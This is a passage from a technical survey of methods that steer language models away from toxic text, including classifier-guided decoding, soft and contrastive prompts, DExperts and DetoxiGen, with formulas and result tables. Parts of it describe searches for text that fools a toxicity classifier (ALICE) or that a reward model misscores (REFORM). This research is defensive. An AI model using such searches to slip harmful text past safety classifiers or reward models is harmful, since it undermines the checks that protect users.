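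An influential early method was PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, built around GPT-2 Medium. It changes the model's internal activations while the model is writing. For each earlier token, a transformer stores vectors that later tokens use in attention. Call this store $H$. PPLM attaches a small classifier to the model's last layer and adds a correction $\Delta H$ to the store, in the direction that makes the desired attribute *a* more likely:

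$$\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The number α sets the step size and γ controls how strongly the formula evens out the steps. PPLM usually takes three to ten of these steps for each token. It computes new gradients for every token it generates, whereas prompt tuning uses gradients only during training.

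Without safeguards, this procedure tends to produce what Dathathri and colleagues call "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", meaning odd text that satisfies the classifier. They prevent this by penalising changes to the model's predictions and by mixing the altered probabilities with the original ones. The language-model term in ALICE's score has a similar function. ALICE is also meant to fool the classifier, but with sentences that a person might plausibly write.

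PPLM reduced the share of toxic output from 63.6% to 4.6% for trigger strings that other researchers had designed to make GPT-2 write racist text. For prompts that only named a group, toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

A classifier can also choose among finished texts instead of steering the writing. Dathathri and colleagues compared the two uses in an experiment on positive and negative tone. People judged that 19% of GPT-2's texts had the requested tone. The share was 42% when the classifier picked the best of several texts, 40% when PPLM steered a single text, and 74% with both.

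PPLM's main drawback is its speed. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) found that PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token with GPT2-XL, about 52 times as long as the model alone. Ordinary classifiers like BERT are also slow, because they have to process the whole text again for every possible next token. In ALICE, scoring 100 tokens for each of ten candidates would take 1,000 runs of HateBERT at every step, or up to 30,000 for one statement.

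GeDi avoids the problem by using a small language model as the classifier. Krause and colleagues trained it on toxic and harmless comments, each marked with its label. The model can then predict the next token under either label, and Bayes' rule turns the predictions into a classification. If both labels are equally common, then

$$P(\text{harmless}\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(x_{1:t}\mid\text{harmless})}{P(x_{1:t}\mid\text{harmless})+P(x_{1:t}\mid\text{toxic})}$$

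Suppose the text so far is equally likely under both labels, and a candidate token has a probability of 0.06 under "harmless" and 0.02 under "toxic". The probability that the text with this token is harmless is then 0.06/0.08, or 75%. Two runs of the small model give this probability for every token in the vocabulary. To strengthen the steering, GeDi raises this probability to a power above 1, then multiplies the result by the large model's probability for the token. In practice, the formula also adjusts for the length of the text. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT2-XL alone.

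Comparing two predictions, which later work calls contrastive decoding, also cancels out what they have in common. Krause and colleagues trained a small model on both positive and negative film reviews. People judged 55% to 65% of its own continuations of book chapter openings to resemble film reviews, compared with only 2% to 16% when it guided GPT2-XL, and the guided text still had the intended tone. A toxicity guide trained on online comments can likewise steer a model without making its text sound like online comments.

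People rated the toxicity of GPT2-XL's text on a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average was 1.45 without GeDi and 1.17 or 1.13 with it, depending on how the guiding model was trained. People rated the writing quality as high with GeDi as without it. Each average comes from only 100 texts.

### FUDGE and the problem of unfinished sentences

A classifier that guides decoding has to score unfinished sentences. "My neighbour is an absolute" might continue with "joy" or with a swear word. HateBERT was trained on complete posts, so its score for such a fragment may mean little. This could distort ALICE's results. For example, a search for benign text could drop a sentence that states a prejudice in order to reject it, because the sentence may look toxic until its last few words.

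*FUDGE*, by Yang and Klein (2021), deals with this by changing how the classifier learns. If a harmless training sentence has 12 tokens, FUDGE turns it into 12 training examples, consisting of the first token, the first two tokens and so on, all with the label "harmless". The classifier thus learns to predict whether the *finished* text will have the attribute. FUDGE combines its prediction with the model's probabilities:

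$$P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1},a)\propto P(a\mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$$

The logarithm of this is ALICE's score with equal weights, apart from a factor of one half that doesn't affect the ranking. But FUDGE usually samples from the resulting distribution instead of searching for the best sequence. If tokens A and B from the earlier example were the only options, FUDGE would choose A 40% of the time and B 60%.

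Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topic and formality, not toxicity. In the hardest experiment, GPT-2 Medium had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a line that rhymed, had the right metre and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, a fine-tuned GPT-2 in 21% and PPLM in none. Shakespeare's own lines passed the same automatic check in 45% of cases. The task is a good test of judging unfinished text because the rhyme must be planned several words ahead. Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute, because its classifier only approximates the true probability and FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

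The problem remains in newer systems that replace the classifier with a *reward model*, which scores how much people would like a response. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model trained on complete responses can give arbitrary scores to partial ones. Training on every partial response also has a weakness, because a dataset usually contains only one or a few endings for each beginning. The label for a beginning therefore reflects those endings rather than the full range the model might write.

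### Calculating the possible endings

Ideally, a decoder would calculate how likely each token is to lead to a toxic ending. That requires adding up the probabilities of all toxic continuations, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible continuations of 20 tokens.

*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) makes the calculation possible by doing it with a *hidden Markov model*, which is much simpler than the language model. A hidden Markov model treats text as the product of moves between a limited number of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next word. What comes next depends only on the current state, so a program can work backwards from the end of the text and combine all possible continuations without listing them. The large model still proposes the words, and the small one estimates future toxicity.

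However, hidden Markov models are bad at using context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about firing someone "after just one". A hidden Markov model makes nearly the same predictions for the next word whether the person is a coach or an employee, although "season" is much more likely for a coach. The paper's method, LTLA, uses the large model's internal state to set the starting point for the hidden Markov model, which then looks ahead as before.

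With GPT-2 Large, LTLA reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.152 and toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015. Yidou-Weng and colleagues label the second measure inconsistently, but toxicity probability fits best. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 29.8, and decoding took 14% longer. The plain hidden Markov model, which also looks ahead, reached 0.163 and 0.016, so almost all of the improvement came from looking ahead. LTLA's better use of context helped more clearly when the model had to write sentences containing required words.

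### Steering with the model's own representations

In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2025), Ko, Chen and colleagues used a language model's own internal vectors instead of a separate classifier. They ran about two million human-rated comments through the model and recorded the vector it computed for the last token of each. They then used the averages and spread of these vectors to calculate a flat boundary between toxic and harmless comments. Their decoder, SASA, measures how far each candidate token would put the text on the harmless side of the boundary, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. In one example, the probability of a token that began a death wish fell from 0.03 to 0.003.

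Ko and colleagues tested SASA on prompts that had consistently drawn toxic text from older models. It cut Llama 2 7B's toxicity probability from 0.974 to 0.447, while RAD, an earlier method that uses a separate reward model, lowered it to 0.499. The reduction was larger in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.892 to 0.171. Ko and colleagues suggest that the internal vectors of an instruction-trained model carry more information about toxicity. Such a model may also need less steering because it already gives harmless continuations a higher probability.

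SASA learns its boundary from complete comments, so it has the same difficulty with unfinished text as HateBERT. Its good results suggest that this difficulty is tolerable, at least for continuations of 20 tokens. Ko and colleagues also combined SASA with a ban on 403 offensive words. With Llama 2, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7.

The published tables are a poor guide to how SASA and LTLA compare with older decoders. Ko and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 0.055 for GeDi, while Yidou-Weng and colleagues report 0.217. Both give GeDi a perplexity of 60.03, which suggests that they scored the same texts with different versions of Perspective. PPLM's reported toxicity also differs, at 0.240 and 0.518, while its perplexity is 32.58 in both papers. A newer method can look better than it is if its texts were scored with a version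 that gives lower toxicity scores.

Any method that steers with a classifier needs a different one to evaluate the results, since a good score from the steering classifier may only mean that the decoder has found text that the classifier misjudges. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) therefore reports scores from both its own classifier and Perspective. This check is useful, but two classifiers can make the same mistakes, particularly on implicit toxicity.

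All these decoders also need access to the model's token probabilities or internal state, which a company may not provide. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes an approach that adjusts the input embeddings and observes how the output changes, without changing the decoding.

### From toxicity classifiers to reward models

The closest successor to ALICE looks for errors in reward models, which companies use to train chatbots. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for good responses that get low scores and bad responses that get high ones. Where ALICE relies on a prompt to produce toxic or harmless text, their method, REFORM, relies on training. One language model has learned to give good responses. Another has learned to give bad ones, from the same human preferences with the labels swapped. To find bad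 responses with high scores, REFORM chooses among the bad model's most likely tokens the one that maximises

$$r(x,[y_{<i},y_i])+\alpha\log\pi^-(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where *r* is the reward model's score for the response so far, $\pi^-$ is the bad model's probability for the token, and α is a weight. The formula has the same two parts as ALICE's. It also scores unfinished responses, which Pathmanathan and Huang accept as a theoretically imperfect shortcut that has worked in practice.

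REFORM then uses the errors to repair the reward model. It starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model separates most confidently and generates new versions of their responses. It keeps a new good response if the reward model scores it below the original bad one, and a new bad response if the reward model scores it above the original good one. It adds these responses to the training data with their intended labels and retrains the reward model.

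Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with Mistral 7B on two sets of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. REFORM was more successful at finding good responses with low scores than random edits or prompting a language model for variations. The simpler methods were about as good at finding bad responses with high scores. After retraining, the reward model lost less accuracy on average when the researchers padded the test responses, or capitalised, repeated or misspelled their harmful words.

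As with ALICE, a search for a wrongly scored response can instead produce one that has actually changed from good to bad, or from bad to good. The reward model's score is then correct, and retraining it on the intended label teaches it the wrong score. Pathmanathan and Huang checked the responses with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 and found that they generally stayed good or bad as intended, but they trained on the responses without having people label them.

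## Soft prompts trained on toxic or harmless text

Scoring every candidate word with a classifier slows a model down and often makes its text less fluent. A soft prompt moves most of that work into training. Once a prompt has been trained to favour harmless text, it can be added before every input, and the frozen model generates text almost as fast as before. Other methods train a prompt on toxic text and use it during decoding to predict which words to avoid.

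### Harmless examples are not enough

The simplest approach is ordinary prompt tuning on sentences that people have labelled harmless. In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) tried this with GPT-2 Large and about 1.4 million harmless online comments. The prompt reduced toxicity less than every other method in their comparison except PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations as it generates text.

Harmless text covers nearly every subject and style, so a prompt trained on it probably learns little about what to avoid. Consistent with this, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained all the weights of GPT-2 Large on harmless comments from the same collection, and its toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell only from 0.520 to 0.464.

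A prompt also picks up features of its training text that have nothing to do with the goal. Zhang and Song used film reviews to train prompts for a positive or negative tone. When the model continued sentences on other subjects, 70% of its positive texts and 57% of its negative ones contained words typical of film reviews.

### DisCup: using the classifier during training

Zhang and Song's own method, DisCup, still trains a single soft prompt, but a classifier sets the targets. For each position in a training comment, it works like this:

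1. The frozen model reads the start of the comment without the soft prompt. The program keeps the few dozen most likely next tokens as candidates.
2. A classifier reads the text with each candidate *c* added and gives a probability $d_c$ that it is harmless.
3. A softmax turns these scores into weights $s_c$. A second softmax does the same with $1-d_c$ and gives weights $s'_c$, which are highest for the most toxic candidates.
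4. The model reads the start again, this time with the soft prompt *P* in front. The program adjusts *P* to lower the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{like}}=-\sum_{c}s_c\log p(c\mid x_{<t},P),\qquad L_{\text{unlike}}=-\sum_{c}s'_c\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t},P)\bigr)$$

The first loss falls as harmless candidates become more likely, and the second, called the *unlikelihood* loss, falls as toxic candidates become less likely. For example, the text might be "My neighbour is an absolute" and the candidates "joy", "menace" and a swear word, with harmless scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With a softmax temperature of 0.2, the weights $s_c$ are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and $s'_c$ are the same numbers in reverse order. Training therefore mostly raises the probability of "joy" and lowers that of the swear word.

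DisCup takes its candidates from the model itself rather than from the training comments, so the prompt is less likely to copy the style of those comments. In the experiment on tone, only about 3% of DisCup's texts contained film-review words. DisCup can also learn from toxic comments, because it uses them only as openings to continue. For toxicity, Zhang and Song used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless comments.

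However, the first loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the weights $s_c$, which depend only on the classifier. If the classifier rates thirty candidates as equally harmless, training pushes the model to make them equally likely, even if the frozen model gives one of them a much higher probability. A short soft prompt can't fully reach that target, but training towards it probably reduces fluency somewhat. Consistent with this, Zhang and Song found that a larger set of candidates improved control but raised perplexity.

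They compared the methods on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Seconds for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 0.108 | 27.4 | not reported |
| DisCup | 0.064 | 39.8 | 0.94 |
| DExperts | 0.086 | 49.7 | 2.54 |
| GeDi | 0.091 | 56.9 | 1.86 |
| PPLM | 0.121 | 48.0 | 37.39 |
| Classifier at every step | 0.062 | 354.8 | not reported |

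Average toxicity here covers all the texts, so its values are much lower than toxicity probabilities based on the worst of 25 continuations. GPT-2 Large alone took 0.78 seconds.

The last row is a simplified version of FUDGE, whose classifier was trained only on complete comments. It reduced toxicity about as much as DisCup, which uses a classifier to train the prompt, but its text was much less fluent, with a far higher perplexity. Ordinary prompt tuning had the lowest perplexity, partly because its text was more repetitive. It produced 0.47 different word pairs per word of text, compared with 0.62 for DisCup.

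The unlikelihood loss made almost no difference to toxicity, which was 0.066 without it. It mattered more for producing positive text from openings that GPT-2 Large always continued negatively. DisCup succeeded 65% of the time with the loss and 50% without it. Zhang and Song didn't run the equivalent test for toxicity, with hostile openings.

About ten soft tokens were enough, and much longer prompts did worse, probably because they are harder to train. For GPT-2 Large, ten soft tokens consist of 12,800 numbers.

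DisCup's results on tone have held up in an independent test. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran twelve published systems on the same four datasets and scored tone with three classifiers instead of one. Most systems did worse than their developers had reported. DisCup produced the requested tone 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 94% to 95% that Zhang and Song had measured on neutral openings. DExperts scored 50.4%, about chance level, although its developers had reported around 95%. A score so close to chance may mean that the tone setting didn't take effect. Lorandi and Belz didn't test toxicity.

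DisCup also shares a weakness with decoders that a classifier guides: if the classifier passes polite insults, training has no reason to discourage them.

### Training two prefixes together

In 2022, Jing Qian and colleagues introduced contrastive prefixes, which use toxic text in training without a separate classifier. These prefixes are a form of prefix tuning, with learned vectors at every layer. One prefix is trained on harmless text and another on toxic text. Training adds a second loss to the usual one for predicting words. This second loss is lower when each prefix makes its own kind of text more likely than the other prefix does. The harmless prefix therefore learns the differences between harmless and toxic text more than the features they share.

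The benefit of contrastive training seems modest. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) reports that, on GPT-2 Medium, ordinary prefixes produced the requested tone 71.9% of the time and contrastive prefixes 78.7%. For topics, the figures were 84.8% and 85.8%. GeDi reached 97.3% for tone, but its perplexity was 127, compared with 23 for contrastive prefixes. *LiFi* (2024) describes prefix methods as needing few resources to train and run but giving weak control. DisCup is a partial exception, perhaps because a classifier gives it more precise targets.

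### Replies that agree with an insult

A reply can contain nothing offensive and still do harm by agreeing with an offensive remark. If a user insults a minority group, "that's so true" is a bad answer, but a classifier given only the reply will not flag it. The same words are fine after a remark about the weather. A prompt that favours polite text doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse if polite text tends to be agreeable.

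Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, trained prefixes that take the user's remark into account. They used DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 that Microsoft trained on Reddit conversations, and kept it frozen. The model first reads the remark together with a learned *meta prefix* and outputs a new prefix that controls the stance of the reply. This new prefix is added, number by number, to an ordinary prefix against toxic language, and the model writes its reply with the combined prefix.

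During training there are two meta prefixes, one for acceptable replies and one for replies that support an offensive remark. To make sure the model treats these differently, Qian and Yan measure the distance $d_s$ between the two stance prefixes that an offensive remark produces, and add a penalty when they are too close:

$$L_s=\max(0.8-d_s,\,0)^2$$

At a distance of 0.5, the penalty is 0.09, and at 0.8 or more it is zero. A similar penalty applies if the acceptable meta prefix produces nearly the same stance prefix, on average, for offensive and inoffensive remarks. The model can therefore learn to recognise offensive remarks without a separate detector. After training, Qian and Yan keep only the prefixes for acceptable replies.

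An automatic classifier scored how far the replies supported the user's remark:

| Method | Support for offensive remarks | Support for other remarks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT alone | 0.253 | 0.262 | 110 |
| Ordinary prefix | 0.323 | 0.369 | 162 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 0.324 | 0.355 | 184 |
| Detector, then prefixes | 0.315 | 0.403 | 159 |
| Stance control | 0.225 | 0.262 | 157 |

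Stance control reduced support for offensive remarks by about a ninth and left support for other remarks unchanged. The three simpler methods all made the model more likely to agree with offensive remarks, even though their training data counted such agreement as unsafe. Qian and Yan found that their prefix against toxic language had learned a general tendency to agree, even though they had balanced the training data by hand to prevent such a bias. Used on its own, the prefix gave a support score of 0.403 over the whole test set.

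The toxicity of the replies themselves barely changed, going from 0.156 to 0.157. DialoGPT had less toxicity to correct than most models because its developers had removed offensive subreddits from its training data. The gains were also small relative to the loss in fluency, and the test had only 300 conversations. Qian and Yan state that a safe stance isn't guaranteed.

### Subtracting a toxic prediction

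The methods so far use toxic text to train a better prompt. *Contrastive decoding* uses a toxic prediction alongside the ordinary one to choose each word. The term originally referred to a way of improving text in general by comparing the predictions of a large model and a small one. Comparing ordinary and toxic predictions in the same way can steer toxicity.

DExperts, the method that Liu, Sap and colleagues built, is the usual point of comparison. It combines a frozen model with two further models, an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. If *P* is the frozen model's probability for a token, and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are those of the expert and anti-expert, the new probability is

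$$\tilde P(x_t)\propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P^+(x_t)}{P^-(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

α sets the strength of the steering. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for toxicity. At that value, a token keeps a quarter of its weight if the anti-expert assigns it twice the probability that the expert does, and all of its weight if the two probabilities are equal. As in GeDi, the comparison cancels much of what the two models share.

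On 10,000 harmless prompts, DExperts reduced toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 and expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.314. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. The method also worked on the smallest GPT-3 model, reducing toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, even though it, like ALICE, could use only the 100 most likely tokens.

Readers noticed the difference less. When they compared individual continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only ten percentage points more often than the reverse. This is consistent with the automatic scores, because toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations.

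With only about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of harmless text, DExperts reduced toxicity roughly as much as GeDi. But it needs two extra trained models, and both have to run alongside the main model for every token. Soft prompts can replace the extra models, because the same frozen model makes different predictions when given a different prompt.

### Compressing 900 tokens into one

Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, started with written examples instead of trained models. They compiled a text of about 900 tokens containing racist, sexist and vulgar sentences, and another containing kind ones, such as "Everyone loves kittens." When one of these texts is placed before its input, GPT-2 predicts words that fit that text.

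The toxic text nearly fills GPT-2's input, which holds 1,024 tokens, and reading it for every prediction takes a lot of computation. Wingate and colleagues therefore trained a short soft prompt to have the same effect. If *c* is the written text, $\theta_n$ is a soft prompt of *n* tokens and *y* is whatever comes next, they minimise

$$\min_{\theta_n}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid c)\,\|\,q(y\mid\theta_n)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

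Here *p* gives the model's predictions after the written text, and *q* gives its predictions after the soft prompt. The KL divergence measures how much these predictions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the written text gives "warm" and "old" probabilities of 0.5 each as the next word, and the soft prompt gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) = 0.14. Training lowers the average divergence over a varied collection of sentences. Each prompt took 75,000 steps and one to four hours to train on one graphics processor.

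A short soft prompt can't preserve everything in a long text. In one test, Wingate and colleagues compressed a paragraph about Frank and Cindy, two bakers in Paris who love to travel, into soft prompts and asked the model questions about it. As the prompts got shorter, specific details were lost sooner than general themes. A single-token prompt lost most of the paragraph but still made "Frank" and "France" more likely than they were with no prompt.

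Losing the details may not harm steering. When Wingate and colleagues compressed a text about cats into 32 soft tokens, 69% of the model's continuations of "I thought the movie was" mentioned cats, compared with 60% for the original text. When they compressed a text with a negative tone, 94% of continuations were negative, compared with 92% for the original. Each rate comes from 100 continuations, so the differences could be chance, but the compressed prompts did no worse than the originals. Combining the two compressed prompts worked less well, with 23% of continuations about cats and 76% negative.

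To steer away from toxicity, they run the model three times for each token: once normally, once with the positive context $c^+$ and once with the toxic context $c^-$. The contexts can be written or compressed. If *a* stands for "not toxic", then

$$p(a\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid c^+,x_{<t})}{p(x_t\mid c^+,x_{<t})+p(x_t\mid c^-,x_{<t})}$$

$$p(x_t\mid a,x_{<t})\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(a\mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

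The first formula gives each token a score between 0 and 1, based on which context makes the token more likely. The second multiplies the model's ordinary probability by that score raised to the power ω, where ω sets the strength of the steering. GeDi uses a similar calculation but takes its two predictions from a separately trained model.

A large ω magnifies small differences in score. A token equally likely in both contexts scores 0.5, one three times as likely in the toxic context scores 0.25, and one 1.5 times as likely in the positive context scores 0.6. With ω = 1, the toxic-leaning token gets half the weight of the neutral one, and the positive-leaning token gets 1.2 times as much. With ω = 10, these factors become about 1/1,000 and 6.

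Wingate and colleagues tested this on a balanced set of 2,000 toxic and harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The compressed contexts reduced toxicity at least as well as the written ones in nearly every case. Soft prompts of one, two or four tokens often gave the lowest toxicity for a given level of fluency. Wingate and colleagues say they don't fully understand why, but their best guess is that a tiny prompt has room only for what the toxic sentences have in common. A written text also makes its own words and subjects more likely, which adds noise to the comparison.

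The contexts mostly concern open abuse. Wingate and colleagues expect their method to work less well against subtle prejudice, including sexism.

### DetoxiGen: a soft prompt that learns only from toxic comments

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes DetoxiGen, which needs no positive context. Niu and colleagues used ordinary prompt tuning to train 100 soft tokens to predict the words of about 160,000 toxic comments. They call the frozen model with these tokens in front the *detoxifier*, although on its own it would write toxic text, and the same model without them the *generator*.

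Both versions read the text so far and predict the next token. If the generator gives a token the probability $P_{\mathrm{GEN}}$ and the detoxifier gives it $P_{\mathrm{DE}}$, the combined value is

$$P=P_{\mathrm{GEN}}+\alpha\,(P_{\mathrm{GEN}}-P_{\mathrm{DE}})$$

The program sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, then divides each value by their total. It considers only tokens in the generator's nucleus, with *p* = 0.9.

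With α = 5, the value Niu and colleagues chose, the formula becomes $6P_{\mathrm{GEN}}-5P_{\mathrm{DE}}$. This is negative whenever

$$P_{\mathrm{DE}}>\tfrac{6}{5}P_{\mathrm{GEN}}=1.2\,P_{\mathrm{GEN}}$$

A token therefore drops out completely if the toxic version finds it more than 1.2 times as likely as the ordinary version does. An invented example shows the effect:

| Token | Generator | Detoxifier | 6 × generator − 5 × detoxifier | Final probability |
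|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Token C disappears even though the toxic version gives it only a slightly higher probability. Token D becomes over four times as likely because it rarely appears at this point in toxic comments. Its new probability doesn't depend on how well it fits the sentence, so strong steering can damage fluency.

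The program can't delete every token at this setting, because the detoxifier would have to give the nucleus a total probability of at least 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. As with top-k and nucleus sampling, a token deleted at one step can still appear at a later one.

On harmless prompts, Niu and colleagues report the following results for GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
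|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| DetoxiGen | 0.254 | 0.115 | 27.5 |

DetoxiGen has the lowest toxicity in the table and loses little fluency, but it is unclear from these numbers whether it beats DExperts on toxicity. The figures for the other methods match those that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, using an older version of Perspective. When Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large without steering on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, they got a toxicity probability of 0.400 instead of 0.520, a gap far too large to be chance. A fairer estimate of DetoxiGen's effect is a drop from 0.400 to 0.115, which is still large.

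DetoxiGen's advantage in fluency is easier to trust, since perplexity doesn't depend on Perspective. It is especially clear against a version of DExperts that also learned only from toxic comments, which reached a toxicity probability of 0.191 with a perplexity of 52.0. One difference is that DExperts uses ratios of probabilities, while DetoxiGen uses differences. Suppose the ordinary model gives a rare token a probability of 0.01 and the toxic model gives it 0.0001, while both give a common token 0.40. With α = 2 and no expert, DExperts computes $P^3/(P^-)^2$, which is 100 for the rare token and 0.4 for the common one, making the rare token 250 times as likely. With the same α, DetoxiGen's formula gives 0.03 and 0.40, so the common token remains much more likely.

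Niu and colleagues found in early experiments that subtracting probabilities worked better than using raw scores, but they didn't publish that comparison. DetoxiGen also trains a soft prompt, whereas DExperts trains a whole model, so the subtraction may not explain all of the difference in their results.

### Stronger steering and worse text

Every method here has a setting that trades toxicity against fluency. In DisCup, it is the number of candidates in training. DExperts and DetoxiGen have α, and Wingate and colleagues have ω. Niu and colleagues tried nine values of α on 1,000 prompts. These are some of their results for GPT-2 Large, with the unsteered model for comparison:

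| α | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.499 | 0.400 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 0.311 | 0.172 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.146 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 0.258 | 0.115 | 26.7 |
| 7 | 0.256 | 0.121 | 28.2 |
| 9 | 0.258 | 0.108 | 29.6 |

Most of the reduction comes at α = 1, where the program deletes a token only if it is more than twice as likely under the toxic version. Above α = 5, perplexity keeps rising but toxicity hardly changes, and its small ups and downs are no larger than chance would produce with 1,000 prompts. By then the program has removed most of the tokens that are more likely under the toxic version, and a higher α mainly distorts the probabilities of the rest.

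At α = 1, perplexity is lower than without steering, but the text isn't necessarily better, because deleting some tokens leaves fewer to choose from, which can make the text more predictable. Perplexity also can't show whether steering makes a model avoid certain subjects. Toxic comments often mention minority groups, so a detoxifier may make the names of those groups more likely, and subtracting it would then push the model away from them. None of these experiments checked how often the steered models still mentioned these groups.

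### Small steering models or a shared one?

If a small model could supply the toxic prediction, steering a large one would take little extra compute. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Wingate and colleagues used each of four sizes of GPT-2 to steer each of the others and found that the smallest models reduced toxicity the most in every case. Liu and colleagues saw a slight difference in the same direction. DExperts had a toxicity probability of 0.118 with small experts and 0.128 with large ones, though perplexity was worse with the small ones (38.2 against 32.4).

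Niu and colleagues found the opposite. This table gives toxicity probabilities for DetoxiGen with different pairs of GPT-2 models:

| Generator | No steering | Small detoxifier | Medium detoxifier | Large detoxifier | XL detoxifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.413 | **0.119** | 0.161 | 0.183 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.413 | 0.195 | **0.149** | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.400 | 0.215 | 0.197 | **0.115** | 0.175 |
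| GPT-2 XL | 0.432 | 0.230 | 0.202 | 0.177 | **0.124** |

Toxicity was lowest when the generator and the detoxifier were the same model. The smallest detoxifier did worst with the largest generator. Llama 2 models showed much the same pattern, except that the 70-billion-weight generator had the same toxicity probability with the smallest detoxifier as when it was its own detoxifier.

The formulas suggest an explanation. Let $P_S$ be what the steering model would predict without its toxic prompt. Then DetoxiGen's correction has two parts:

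$$P_{\mathrm{GEN}}-P_{\mathrm{DE}}=(P_{\mathrm{GEN}}-P_S)+(P_S-P_{\mathrm{DE}})$$

The first part is the difference between the two models, which has nothing to do with toxicity. It is zero if they are the same model, but otherwise the program multiplies it by five at α = 5. The second part is the effect of the toxic prompt, which is what the method should subtract.

Wingate and colleagues avoid the problem because both of their contexts go through the same steering model. That model's peculiarities affect both predictions, and much of their effect cancels out. DExperts likewise compares an expert and an anti-expert of the same size. So the results may not conflict, because the two predictions that a method compares should come from the same kind of model, but the generator can be a different one.

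This doesn't explain why small models steered *better* in the experiments by Wingate and colleagues. They used the same ω for every pair, and small models may react more strongly to the toxic context. If so, a large steering model with a higher ω might do just as well. They reported only toxicity for these pairs, so it isn't clear how much the small models reduced fluency. A fair test would compare the pairs at equal perplexity.

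Using the same model as generator and detoxifier gave the lowest perplexity for only three of the seven generators in Niu and colleagues' tables, although they write that it gives the most fluent text. GPT-2 XL, for example, had a perplexity of 19.8 with its own detoxifier and 18.5 with the smallest one. Subtracting a weaker model's predictions can make text more fluent, which was the original purpose of contrastive decoding.

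The choice also depends on whether memory or speed matters more. A shared model saves memory because the soft prompt is the only addition, but the full model has to make two predictions for each token. A small steering model takes extra memory but runs faster.

### Two opposing prompts for chat models

Adversarial Contrastive Decoding applies the same idea to models that answer requests. In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one soft prompt to favour refusing harmful requests and another to favour the opposite. At each step, they subtract α times the raw scores under the second prompt from the raw scores under the first.

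They tested seven models on five collections of harmful requests, with ChatGPT as the judge. On average, 71.4% of the answers were harmless with a written safety instruction, 85.4% when they contrasted the safety instruction with no instruction, and 92.4% with the two learned prompts. The gains were largest for models with little safety training. A version of Llama 2 7B without such training went from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Vicuna 13B went from 92.2% to 97.2%. The official chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 already scored between 98% and 100%, so they had little room to improve.

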